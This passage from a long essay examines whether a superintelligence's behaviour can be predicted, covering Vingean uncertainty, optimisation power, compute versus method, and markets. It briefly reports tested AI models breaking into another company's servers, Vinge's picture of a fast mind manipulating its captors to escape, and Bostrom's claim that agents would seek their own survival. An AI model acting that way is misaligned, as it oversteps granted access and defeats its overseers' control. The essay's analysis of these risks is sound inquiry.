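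In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky says he believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so he would predict the same next move for either man, the best one he could find. But his belief does lead him to expect that a game between them will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov. He cannot say which position it will be, but a win for Mr. G would count against his belief.

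His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction he doesn't know which way the friend will turn, yet he is confident that they will arrive. Unlike an astronomer, who predicts where Mars will be next year by calculating forwards from where the planets are now, the passenger can't calculate any step of the journey. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived on the other side of the city, because he only has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the streets.

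Readers of the post objected that a pinball also takes a path nobody can calculate and ends up in the hole at the bottom, though gravity isn't intelligent. One of them added that a thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will come on. The thermostat is a fair example, and it shows that a predictable result need not take much intelligence. The pinball is different because it stops if someone blocks the hole, whereas the friend would drive around a closed road. More intelligence lets an agent get around more kinds of obstacle. A thermostat can keep a room warm on a cold night but not during a power cut, when a person would light a fire.

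Vinge's argument conflates actions with results. The Deep Blue example shows that a lesser mind cannot predict everything a greater one will do. To draw a conclusion about the course of events, Vinge also needs to show that a lesser mind cannot predict the results of those actions, and the examples of Kasparov and the driver show that it sometimes can.

### Vingean uncertainty

Writers on AI have since called the passenger's state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge. A person has it when they cannot compute an agent's choices but expect those choices to turn out well for the agent.

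Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) uses a thought experiment about chess to distinguish the unpredictability of an intelligent mind from ordinary uncertainty. In each position, Yudkowsky estimates how likely Kasparov is to make each legal move, and a computer picks a move at random with those probabilities. He is then exactly as unsure of the computer's next move as he is of Kasparov's. But he knows that the computer would lose to Kasparov, because it will sometimes make terrible moves that Kasparov would not.

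The example still works despite a commenter's objection that it was a cheat. The commenter argued that a good forecaster would give no probability to a move Kasparov would never make, so the computer would never make it either. But suppose one in fifty of Kasparov's moves looks dreadful to Yudkowsky, and Yudkowsky's probabilities reflect this. The computer will then also make a dreadful-looking move one time in fifty, so about 55 per cent of 40-move games will contain at least one. The two players surprise Yudkowsky equally often, but Kasparov makes these moves when they work, whereas the computer makes them at random.

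Another commenter pointed out that someone who moves completely at random is also hard to predict from move to move, even though his opponent can be confident of beating him. Surprising behaviour alone is therefore not evidence of a superior mind. An observer needs another reason to expect the surprises to work, and with Kasparov that reason is his record.

Notes on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI, propose that when an agent with such a record makes a surprising choice, onlookers should revise their own view of the options. Human professionals thought that AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, was making mistakes when it was playing well. If an onlooker thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, she should conclude that X is worse than she thought or that Y is better, not that the program has blundered.

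Expecting the stronger player to make good moves and win usually works in an ordinary game, but it can fail when a program has a weakness that nobody has found yet. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human professional, in 14 games out of 15, using a strategy that another program had discovered. A spectator who trusted KataGo's strength would have mistaken its losing moves for good ones and bet on the wrong player. An agent's past successes support predictions only about similar situations.

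### Counting the outcomes

*Measuring Optimization Power*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from 2008, defines optimisation power as a measure of how small a share of the possible outcomes an agent reliably reaches. To calculate it, one needs the agent's ranking of the outcomes and a way of counting them. One divides the total number of outcomes by the number that rank at least as high as the one the agent reached. The base-2 logarithm of the result is the optimisation power in bits.

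Suppose there are a million equally likely outcomes. An agent that reliably reaches one of the best ten hits a target of one in 100,000, which is log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. An agent that reliably reaches the best one hits a target of one in 1,000,000, which is about 19.9 bits.

| What the agent reliably reaches | Optimisation power | Outcomes left for an observer who knows the ranking |
|---|---|---|
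| Any outcome | 0 bits | 1,000,000 |
| One of the better half | 1 bit | 500,000 |
| One of the best thousand | 10.0 bits | 1,000 |
| One of the best ten | 16.6 bits | 10 |
| The single best | 19.9 bits | 1 |

In this setting, greater ability makes the result more predictable, because each extra bit halves the number of outcomes the observer has to consider.

The table also shows two limits on an agent's results. A capable agent avoids nearly everything on the list, which narrows the range of outcomes it might produce. And no agent can exceed 19.9 bits here, however intelligent it is, because nothing ranks above the best outcome, just as no agent can exceed the maximum on Legg and Hutter's scale. The last few bits may be worth very little, since they measure rank rather than value. If the ten best outcomes are equally good vaccines, going from one of the best ten to the very best adds 3.3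 bits but saves no more lives.

Outcomes in the real world are not equally likely, so a measure of an agent's optimisation depends on what would have happened without it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, represents this with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The choice of default can greatly change the result. Suppose a doctor's patients all recover from their colds within a fortnight. Recovery is a small target among all the states a human body could be in, but if 95 per cent of the patients would have recovered without her, she has contributed less than a tenth of a bit of optimisation.

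One of Yudkowsky's readers complained that the measure mostly reflects the size of the problem and ignores how many attempts the agent needed. Yudkowsky did not equate the measure with intelligence, which he defined as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The complaint matters less for Vinge's question, because a forecaster wants to know how many outcomes are left, however hard the agent worked to exclude the others. Another reader made the more important point that ability narrows outcomes only where the agent can influence them, and no agent can influence a fair roulette wheel.

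### When nobody knows the goal

The observer in the table knows how the agent ranks all million outcomes. Without that knowledge, greater intelligence makes the agent harder to predict. Suppose a clumsy agent can bring about only a thousand of the outcomes and gets one of them at random. A capable agent can bring about any of the million and reliably gets one of its ten favourites, but the observer doesn't know which ten those are.

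| | Outcomes left with the clumsy agent | Outcomes left with the capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observer knows what the agent wants | 1,000 | 10 |
| Observer has no idea what the agent wants | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The capable agent is a hundred times easier to predict for an observer who knows its goal, but a thousand times harder for one who doesn't. Vinge and Yudkowsky can therefore both be right, about different observers.

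Predicting that a strong chess player will win depends on knowing that he is trying to win, which is easy to overlook because the rules of chess set the goal. If a gambler had paid Kasparov to lose, Kasparov's skill would help him make the loss look genuine. A spectator who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of such a bribe cannot be more than 90 per cent sure that Kasparov will win, and further evidence of his brilliance won't raise that limit. Likewise, if a machine can achieve almost any goal, nearly all the remaining uncertainty about the outcome may be about which goal it has.

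Inferring a mind's goal from what happens risks circular reasoning, which *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrates with coin tosses. Any particular sequence of thirty tosses has about a one in a billion chance of occurring, so anyone who supposes that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up can credit that mind with 30 bits of optimisation power. The same reasoning would find 30 bits of optimisation power in every run of thirty tosses, even though the results are random.

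Yudkowsky answers by counting bits. Specifying the sequence that the mind supposedly wanted takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits in describing the tosses, so the supposition gains nothing. But if the next thirty tosses repeat the sequence exactly, the same supposition predicts them all with no additional bits. An observer should use some of the evidence to infer what an agent wants and how capable it is, then check whether those guesses predict the rest. This avoids circular reasoning, and people do it all the time. After watching a stranger play twenty games of chess, they can be fairly sure that he will try to win the twenty-first.

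The method helps less when different goals lead to the same behaviour for a long time. A driver heading for a hotel beside the airport and one heading for the terminal make the same turns until the last junction, so a passenger could watch for an hour without learning which driver he is with. A superintelligence would probably face choices that no earlier machine had faced, and people would have the least evidence about which goal it was pursuing when it reached them.

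Some predictions about an agent don't depend on its final goal, at least if its aims are large and long-term. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that agents with very different aims would seek some of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. But predicting that an agent will acquire resources leaves open nearly everything people would want to know about the world afterwards.

### Knowing the goal and still being surprised

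Even a known goal can leave most of the future uncertain. If a machine's goal is to end malaria, it might develop a vaccine, wipe out the mosquitoes that carry the parasite or move everybody out of the tropics. "There will be no more malaria" would be a correct prediction in each case. But if malaria is gone in a quarter of the million outcomes, that prediction removes only 2 of the 19.9 bits of uncertainty. The rest depends on how the machine ranks the different ways of succeeding. A chess spectator who only wants to know who will win doesn't need this further information.

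An agent may also disturb whatever it doesn't care about. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a switch that decides whether the world is saved. By the second law of thermodynamics, forcing the switch into the right position creates some disorder elsewhere, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, which the agent can allow because the photon doesn't matter to it. Similarly, a freezer keeps peas at a steady −18°C but warms the kitchen. The analogy with larger side effects is loose, since a photon harms nobody. But a machine could make one thing highly predictable while disrupting much else. If it disrupted people's lives, they could know its goal perfectly and still be unable to foresee their own future.

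Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if an observer cannot imagine everything it might do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the chessboard but easy to contain everywhere else, because the novice knows that the program will not knock the board over. That confidence comes from knowing what the program can affect rather than from any knowledge of chess.

People could not be so confident about a superintelligence that was free to act in the world. The cap of 19.9 bits assumed that the list of a million outcomes was complete. If the machine can find a billion, the cap rises to 29.9 bits, and the outcome it prefers is probably one that the observer never listed. It would still narrow the possibilities more than any lesser agent could, but people would not have seen all of those possibilities.

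A model doesn't need superhuman intelligence to surprise people who know its goal. The testers whose OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face knew the models' task, but they evidently hadn't considered that the models might target another company's servers. Testers would be more likely to make that mistake with more capable models.

### What a butterfly knows about people

Insects cope with humans without knowing human goals. People who thought superhuman minds would be incomprehensible often said that such minds would be to humans as humans are to insects. Hal Finney took the comparison seriously in a July 1998 reply, which he reposted that September at the start of the discussion that Finney and colleagues preserve.

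Finney granted that insects don't understand humans, but added that they probably don't understand anything. For a fairer comparison, he considered whether insects have a model of the world that also works for people. A butterfly's instincts amount to a simple model of its surroundings, which lets it find flowers, avoid predators and rest when it needs to. Finney thought this model worked reasonably well for people too. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and this is a successful prediction because some humans do try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around people, often to people's detriment, without understanding mortgages or symphonies. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about far greater minds, at the level of detail that people can grasp.

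This refutes the claim that a much lesser mind can predict *nothing* about a greater one. But it is only partly reassuring, because Finney chose insects that had done well. The Rocky Mountain locust swarmed over the American West in the 1870s and was extinct within a few decades, probably because farmers had ploughed the valleys where it laid its eggs. An instinct to flee from large animals could not have helped it. The locust could not conceive of the human actions that mattered most to it, and Vinge would expect people to be in the same position with a greater intelligence.

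The successful insects also owe their instincts to evolution. Countless butterflies died as natural selection adapted their species to living among large animals, and people would have no comparable history with superintelligence. But people can reason about things they have never met, and they can follow explanations. Someone who could never have found a mathematical proof can often check it line by line, which a butterfly cannot do. The insect comparison exaggerates the gap in this respect, though an explanation from a superintelligence would help only if it chose to give one and gave it honestly.

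### Whether people must predict alone, and whom

People as they are now are less intelligent than a superintelligence almost by definition, but they would not have to predict its behavior unaided. A poor chess player with a good program on his phone can often say what a grandmaster will do next. People might use one superintelligence to predict another, or become more intelligent themselves by two of the routes Vinge describes. Relying on a machine's forecast brings back the problem of goals, because people would have to know whether its goals would lead it to tell them the truth.

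The premise that superintelligences will drive events is too broad. Astronomers can predict that a total solar eclipse will cross Cornwall on 23 September 2090 without knowing who will be in charge by then. Vinge presumably meant events that minds control, such as inventions, wars and the running of an economy. For these, it matters how many superintelligences there are.

Yudkowsky could predict the result of Kasparov's game because Kasparov was the stronger player. If Kasparov had played someone equally good, Yudkowsky would have known both players' goals but been much less sure who would win. When agents of similar strength want incompatible things, each keeps the others from steering the outcome, so knowing their goals is no longer enough to predict the result, as with prices in a market.

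Greater intelligence on both sides of a contest can make both the players' actions and the result less predictable, even when everyone knows what the players want. In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, because an opponent can exploit any pattern. Two perfect players would therefore each win about a third of the rounds and draw the rest, and no observer could predict a round better than by guessing. Two weak players are easier to predict because they have habits.

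Competition does not always have this effect. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to get past each other without crashing, so a passenger can be fairly confident that they won't crash. A forecaster facing several superintelligences would need to know where their aims conflict as well as what each one wants.

### How much of the horizon is left

A novice can do better than a coin flip at predicting who will win when Deep Blue plays another novice, and nothing in Vinge's argument rules out similar predictions about more intelligent machines whose goals people know. If the future beyond the horizon were absolutely unpredictable, no forecast could beat a coin flip. Mitchell Porter joked at the end of the 1998 discussion that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity "by the expedient of listing various possibilities and flipping a coin", and had confirmed, among other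 things, that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to human beings. Absolute unpredictability would also make it pointless to try to build such machines safely, since nobody could say which design was more likely to end well.

People still could not work out in advance *how* a much greater mind would get what it wanted, and often could not say what the world would look like afterward. This weaker claim is close to the reduced position Vinge took in his 1998 exchange with Hanson. It is a claim about degree, so it does not imply a date after which the future becomes unpredictable. A machine would surprise its makers occasionally if it were slightly more intelligent than they were, and constantly if it were far more intelligent. In either case, how much they could foresee would depend less on the size of the gap than on how well they knew the machine's aims, what it could do, and whether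 anything equally capable opposed it.

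## Is superintelligence only more processing power?

A machine that works much as a human mind does might still far outdo people by thinking faster, remembering more and running in thousands of copies. On this deflationary view, superintelligence is ordinary intelligence with more operations, memory and time.

A forecaster could defend the singularity as a meaningful forecast by treating superintelligence as more processing power. Abilities do not fit on one scale, but engineers can count operations per second and bytes of memory. If a superintelligence is a mind with a million times the compute of a human brain, the word has a fairly exact meaning and a forecaster can give a date for its arrival.

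But this definition measures a mind's resources rather than its abilities. An African elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human's. Nobody concludes that elephants are three times as intelligent, partly because most of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Similarly, a data centre that only counted upwards would use far more compute than a chess program but could not play chess.

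Critics use the same view to argue that no new kind of intelligence is coming. In a paper on the term "superintelligence", Jennings says that researchers make a category error when they treat better equipment as a different kind of mind. He prefers to call the machines "super-equipped".

### The eight modes

To argue that superintelligence could only be better equipment, Jennings first defines intelligence as the capacity to resolve incoherence under constraint. This roughly means making conflicting demands and incomplete information fit together with limited resources. He then argues that there are only eight ways, or modes, of doing this, which he derives from three types of constraint and four mechanisms for dealing with them. In his view, a mind that uses all eight as well as possible has reached a ceiling, and more compute cannot add a ninth mode.

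Three types and four mechanisms make twelve combinations, so a total of eight requires four of them to be impossible or duplicates. That total depends on the arguments for excluding those four and for choosing these types and mechanisms in the first place. Someone who divided up constraints differently would get a different total. The fact that nobody can think of a ninth mode is weak evidence that none exists, because a mind that lacked one would be unable to think of it.

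Even a complete list of the components of intelligence would not show that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. Engineers can build every digital circuit from one component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. This one-item list is enough to build both a pocket calculator and a computer that runs the world's best chess program.

Dogs are also a problem for the argument. If a dog has all eight modes, then the difference between dogs and people requires no new ones, and an equally large difference between people and machines might not either. If a dog lacks some of them, then new modes have appeared before.

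Jennings grants that more compute changes which outcomes a system can reach. That is enough for most forecasts, because Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, regardless of how a machine achieves it. A machine could therefore qualify by far exceeding people in virtually every domain, even if it used the same basic operations they do.

### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, as Pablo and Leo put it in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Quality superintelligence*, "qualitatively much more intelligent".

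The wiki's wording is close to circular. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, explains more helpfully that a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, although it need not be better at the tasks they can do. In one analogy, Bostrom compares people who have a particular cognitive ability with people who lack it. For example, someone with severe face blindness may not recognize her own sister in a photograph, however long she looks at it.

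The deflationary view is correct if the collective and quality forms both reduce to speed and memory. The collective form very nearly does. Suppose a job takes one person 100 hours, and 10 of those hours go to steps that have to be done in order. Ten people who share the rest equally will finish in 19 hours. A thousand people will still need just over 10 hours, even if they spend no time talking to one another. One person who works ten times as fast will finish in 10 hours, and one who works a hundred times as fast will finish in 1 hour.

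The reading guide concludes that, in general, a comparable fast mind can do anything a group can do, at least as well. Groups benefit from members who know different things and approach problems differently, but a fast mind could try those approaches in turn. A single processor already imitates a group this way when it runs many programs by switching between them. It needs enough memory to hold them all, so collective superintelligence reduces to speed plus memory.

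The reduction does not work in the other direction, because adding people cannot speed up steps that have to happen in order. A commenter on the guide claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and he blamed poor organization. A physicist who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, replied that the easy discoveries are made first. His first experiment in the field had been simple, and each later one was much harder. The figures fit both explanations, and under either one, the number of people working is a poor guide to what they will achieve.

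Quality is harder to reduce to processing power. Vinge had already contrasted it with speed in his 1993 talk, where he called a mind that merely thinks fast "weak superhumanity". He thought such a mind could still be dangerous, and asked his audience to imagine being locked up by captors who thought a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the captors' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape.

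"Strong superhumanity" would need more than faster processing. Vinge could not say exactly what it would be like, but he compared it with speeding up a dog's mind: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He allowed that the answer might change if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He thought that many speculations about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind, in which a mind merely runs faster, and that the strong kind was a better guide to what would follow a singularity.

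Bostrom took a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book. He listed faster processing among the advantages of machines, but also better architectures and learning algorithms, and he thought these "qualitative" advantages might matter more than processing power and memory. So Jennings is wrong if he means that writers on superintelligence have only ever had equipment in mind. Jennings could answer that a better learning algorithm is still a better use of the eight modes. But then "the same cognitive architecture" covers nearly any improvement, and it would not be surprising that machines will keep it.

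The dog example appeals to intuition and is not a proof. A deflationist can accept it and reply that a dog's brain lacks some general ability that human brains have, and that once a mind has that ability, only its speed and memory can improve.

### What any computer can compute

In 1936, Turing described a machine that could imitate any other computing machine, and a patient person with pencil and paper can do the same. A participant in *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's chapter, cites a note in the book that makes this point about people. The participant asks how a quality superintelligence differs from a fast one if humans can already solve every computable problem very slowly.

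David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found the field of quantum computing, thinks that it does not. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, rejected the worry that people might be to machines as insects are to people. His argument has five steps:

1. All thinking is computation.
2. Any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other.
3. Human brains have such a set.
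4. Human brains can therefore think anything a machine can think, given enough speed and memory.
5. Technology can give people as much speed and memory as machines have.

Most people who forecast superintelligence already accept that thinking is computation. The argument is weak at its fourth step, where the meaning of "can" is unclear, and at its fifth, which may be false.

Deutsch conceded to Patel in the podcast interview *David Deutsch* that people could not solve some travelling-salesman problems within the age of the universe. In these problems, a salesman has to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10^30 possible routes. A computer that checked a billion routes a second could solve the problem in principle, but trying them all would take about 140 trillion years, or 10,000 times the age of the universe.

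Lack of memory can make a task impossible rather than slow. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites proofs that simple types of machine cannot recognize patterns that more complex ones can. For example, a machine with only ten internal states and nowhere to write cannot check whether every opening bracket in a formula has a partner when the brackets are nested fifty deep, because it cannot count that high. People can write things down, but they would face the same limit if a problem needed more paper than they could ever fill or read.

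*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch makes a category mistake by treating universality in theory as if it were performance in practice. It points out that all general-purpose computers are universal but not equally capable. This is a good objection, but the fault is an ambiguity rather than a category error. "People can run this program" is true if there is no deadline and false if the deadline is a human lifetime, but it is meaningful in both senses.

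Deutsch answers with the fifth step, that people can upgrade themselves. He quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I", and expects better technology to extend what people can do with such aids. Patel doubted that anyone could expand the brain's speed and memory so easily. Using a computer doesn't make the brain itself any faster. Hutter argues that if people joined their brains to ever better computers, the artificial part would do more and more of the thinking until the biological part was superfluous. If he is right, such upgrades would hardly show that human brains can keep up.

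Running a program also differs from understanding what it does. In *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of formal logic, but without knowing why he was doing it or being able to work out a rule he had forgotten. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) distinguishes the two as well. It calls humans universal in the sense that there is no theoretical limit on the computations a mind can build into its own thinking, rather than just follow by rote. But it adds that a change in cognitive limits could still change which ideas actual people can express.

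In *The Beginning of Infinity*, as quoted in the LessWrong discussion, Deutsch also argues that if some things made sense only to superhuman minds, and faster computers could not help people understand them, the world would not be explicable. He compares believing this to believing in the supernatural. However, an explanation can be too long for people without being supernatural. In 2016 three computer scientists produced a 200-terabyte proof about ways of colouring the whole numbers. Reading it at a page a minute, without sleeping, would take about 190,000 years. Computers can check the proof, so people have good reason to believe the theorem, but it is less clear whether anyone understands why it is true.

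Deutsch's own view of apes also counts against the idea that processing power is all that matters. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a fully human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons, even though it has far less memory than a human brain. If he is right, an ape mainly lacks the right program. Deutsch believes that only more speed and memory could improve on the human program, because the ability to explain things comes all at once. But he calls this a guess, and universality does not establish it, because two universal programs can differ enormously in how long they take to find the same explanation.

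### How much a better method is worth

The salesman can avoid the 140-trillion-year wait by using a better method, which Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962. For each possible group of cities, and each city in the group where a route could end, it keeps only the shortest route through the whole group. For 30 cities this takes roughly a trillion steps, so the same computer would finish in about a quarter of an hour if it had enough memory.

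A deflationist can correctly reply that the better method is equivalent to a faster computer, since a fast enough computer could find the same route by trying every route. But how much faster it would need to be depends on the problem.

| Cities | Routes to check one by one | Steps with the better method | Speed-up the method is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 181,440 | about 100,000 | less than 2 |
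| 20 | 6 × 10^16 | about 400 million | about 150 million |
| 30 | 4.4 × 10^30 | about a trillion | about 5 × 10^18 |

How much compute it takes to make up for a worse method therefore depends on the size of the problem. The better method hardly matters for ten cities, but for thirty, no computer that anyone could build would make up for not having it. This is a reasonable meaning for "quality" in Bostrom's third form of superintelligence. A quality superintelligence would have methods whose results people could match in principle, but only with more compute than they could obtain.

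More compute may also change which method is best. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) argues that human intelligence has the form it does partly because lives are short and each person has one brain of fixed capacity. People have to learn from few examples because they will not get many. A machine that could practise for the equivalent of a thousand lifetimes would face a different problem, and the best solution might look quite unlike human thought, so adding only compute could still lead to a different kind of mind.

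### Speeding up minds and their worlds

Hutter (2012) separates speed from intelligence with a series of thought experiments. He calls a rapid increase in compute a "speed explosion" and imagines minds that exist as software in a simulated world.

Suppose engineers double the speed of a computer that runs a simulated world and the minds in it. A woman inside who boils an egg for four minutes still waits four minutes by her own clock, although only two pass outside. Nobody inside could detect the change unless they could see the outside world, which would seem to slow down. Even if the computer sped up so quickly that an endless future inside took a finite time outside, nobody inside would become more intelligent.

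If the engineers used the extra compute to add minds, each mind would have the same limits as before. The society might produce more inventions a year, and Hutter says it might become more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he sees no clear tendency for larger groups to make better decisions.

If the minds speed up but the world does not, they can think for longer between events. This should improve their decisions, but it does not give them any more information. A doctor who has to wait two days for a bacterial culture would, if her mind ran a thousand times faster, wait for what felt like five and a half years. She could reconsider every symptom and recall everything she had ever read, but she would still not know which bacterium the patient had. If the world sped up and her mind did not, she would get more test results for each decision but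 have less time to think about them.

Hutter suspects there is a limit to what a mind can get out of a fixed amount of information. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out a similar objection, that small errors grow until they ruin a prediction, so predicting further ahead takes exponentially more resources. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would then extend the forecast by only about twenty days, and thinking harder about the old measurements would extend it by less. Extra calculation helps much more where errors grow more slowly, as in predicting eclipses.

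Observers outside the computer would have trouble following the fast society. They could record it and play it back slowly, but if it ran a thousand times faster than they did, nearly three years would pass inside for each day they spent watching. Eventually their equipment could not keep up. The records might not make sense anyway, since an efficient society would compress its information. Compression removes patterns, so perfectly compressed data look like random noise to anyone who does not know how to unpack them. Hutter doubts that the observers would still connect what they saw with intelligence. He asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders experience one.

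A singularity could have happened without anyone noticing, but the insiders could also find out. They could keep a copy of an early mind, then give the copy and a recent mind the same new problems and the same number of computing steps. If the recent mind solved no more problems, the society had only become faster. Outsiders could run the same test if the insiders were willing to answer questions. Outsiders would probably also see more than noise, because Hutter expects the insiders to send out blueprints for better computers, and anyone can check whether a computer works.

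Hutter thinks speed and intelligence overlap. He imagines two programs that always give the same answers, one faster than the other, and asks whether the faster one is more intelligent. If the programs play chess, they will do equally well by correspondence, but the faster one will win timed games if the slower one keeps running out of time. Most other tasks have deadlines too, so speed is often part of what people mean by ability. But it is only part, since humans are, as Hutter says, "not faster but more intelligent than dogs".

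### Chess and Go

Chess programs provide the longest record of what compute and method each contribute. Deutsch claims that every improvement since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from confining a program's attention to the most promising moves, but this leaves out the contribution of speed. Around 1980 Ken Thompson, co-designer of the chess machine Belle, played versions of it against each other that differed only in how far ahead they searched. Searching further ahead alone added roughly 200 rating points per extra half-move, enough to score about 76 per cent against the shallower version.

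Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Go has too many possible moves for this kind of search to work well. When AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in 2015, it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had, because it used neural networks trained on earlier games to choose which moves to consider. In chess results that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, and lost 6. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

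The thousandfold difference in positions doesn't measure the difference in compute, because AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each position, ran on special chips, and had already played 44 million games against itself in training. The match still shows that the number of positions a program examines, which once seemed a natural measure of its power, was a poor guide to its strength.

In 2020 Stockfish's developers gave it a small neural network that could judge positions quickly, and the combination of fast, extensive search and learned judgement soon made it the strongest program again. In 2024 researchers at DeepMind built a network that chose its moves without searching ahead at all. It reached a grandmaster-level rating in fast online games, but most of the computing had taken place before the game began, including the roughly 15 billion Stockfish judgements it had learned from.

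### Language models

Researchers have tried to measure improvements in language-model methods by how much compute they save. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, a developer who kept the same computers for two years could achieve what would previously have taken eight times as much compute, a gain that a forecast based on hardware alone would miss.

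In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of the gains, which they put at an estimated 22,000-fold over the whole period. By testing individual innovations on small models and adding estimates from other studies, they could account for less than 100-fold. Most of the rest seems to have come from switching to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Its advantage over the older design grows as developers use more compute. As with the travelling salesman, the benefit of a better method depends on the size of the job, so nobody can simply divide past progress into a share due to compute and a share due to ideas.

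Since late 2024 developers have also improved models' answers by letting them reason for longer. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) added the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop, which made it continue. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 50 to 57 per cent, but the gains stopped after about six extensions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) found tasks on which longer reasoning made models worse. On simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, for example, models gave those details more attention when they reasoned for longer. Hutter argued in 2012 that more compute improves decisions only if the algorithm uses it well.

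Using more compute on each puzzle can raise a model's score on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, reported in December 2024 that an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute. In 2026 it verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at a cost of 52 cents a task. The newer model probably had more compute in training, cheaper chips and more practice on similar puzzles, so better methods don't explain all of the improvement. But the amount of compute it used on each puzzle would not have predicted its score.

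Memory raises the same question as thinking time. A language model can use only a limited amount of material at once, which developers call its context. A long task can produce far more than fits, so some has to be left out.

Managing a context largely means deciding what to keep, what to summarize and what to drop. A deflationist could say that context is memory and memory is equipment, which is partly right, since a larger context holds more. But extra room doesn't help a system find the information it needs, just as a bigger notebook doesn't help a detective find the right page among a thousand pages of notes.

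The deflationary view is still a good answer to anyone who calls superintelligence incoherent. If engineers could build a machine that did everything the best human experts do, then run thousands of copies of it a million times faster, the result would far exceed people at many tasks without any new ingredient. But this assumes that they already have the machine. Extra compute would not supply its program, just as speeding up a dog's mind would not make it a human mind. Forecasting ability from compute therefore also requires a claim about what programs will do with that compute.

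## Societies and markets as a test of the unpredictability claim

People have pooled their thinking for thousands of years in armies, churches, companies and markets. These institutions do things no member could do alone, and nobody predicts them well. Critics have drawn two arguments from this, each against a different definition of the singularity.

The argument from unpredictability:

1. A singularity is a point past which prediction fails.
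2. Prediction already fails for markets, the weather and societies.
3. Singularities are therefore common, and there would be nothing special about another one.

The argument from collective intelligence:

1. A singularity is the arrival of intelligence greater than any person's.
2. Firms and markets already achieve what no person can do or even grasp.
3. The singularity has therefore already happened.

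Neither argument treats the forecast as a category error. If every stock exchange is a singularity, then "there will be a singularity" is meaningful and true but almost uninformative, because stock exchanges already exist.

### Not knowing the outcome and not knowing the odds

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, called the stock market a "rolling singularity" because it is unpredictable, and he thought most of the weather qualified too. Futurists had always been bad at predicting, so he asked what was supposed to be new about an unpredictable future.

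One of his readers objected that people know a great deal about markets and the weather. American shares have returned roughly 10 per cent a year since the 1920s, before inflation, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. A pension fund can use figures like these to plan decades ahead without knowing what prices will do next week. Climate scientists argue about whether the world will warm by two degrees or four, but none of them expects orders of magnitude more. After a singularity, the reader thought, nobody could say whether there would be any humans, whether economic growth would shoot up, or whether life would go on much as before with better technology.

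This reply relies on the difference between not knowing an outcome and not knowing its distribution, meaning how probable each possible outcome is. Someone about to roll a fair die doesn't know what will come up, but she knows each number has a one in six chance. If she suspects the die is loaded but doesn't know how, she doesn't know the distribution either, though she can still list the six possible results. Someone guessing what is in a sealed crate can't even list the possibilities.

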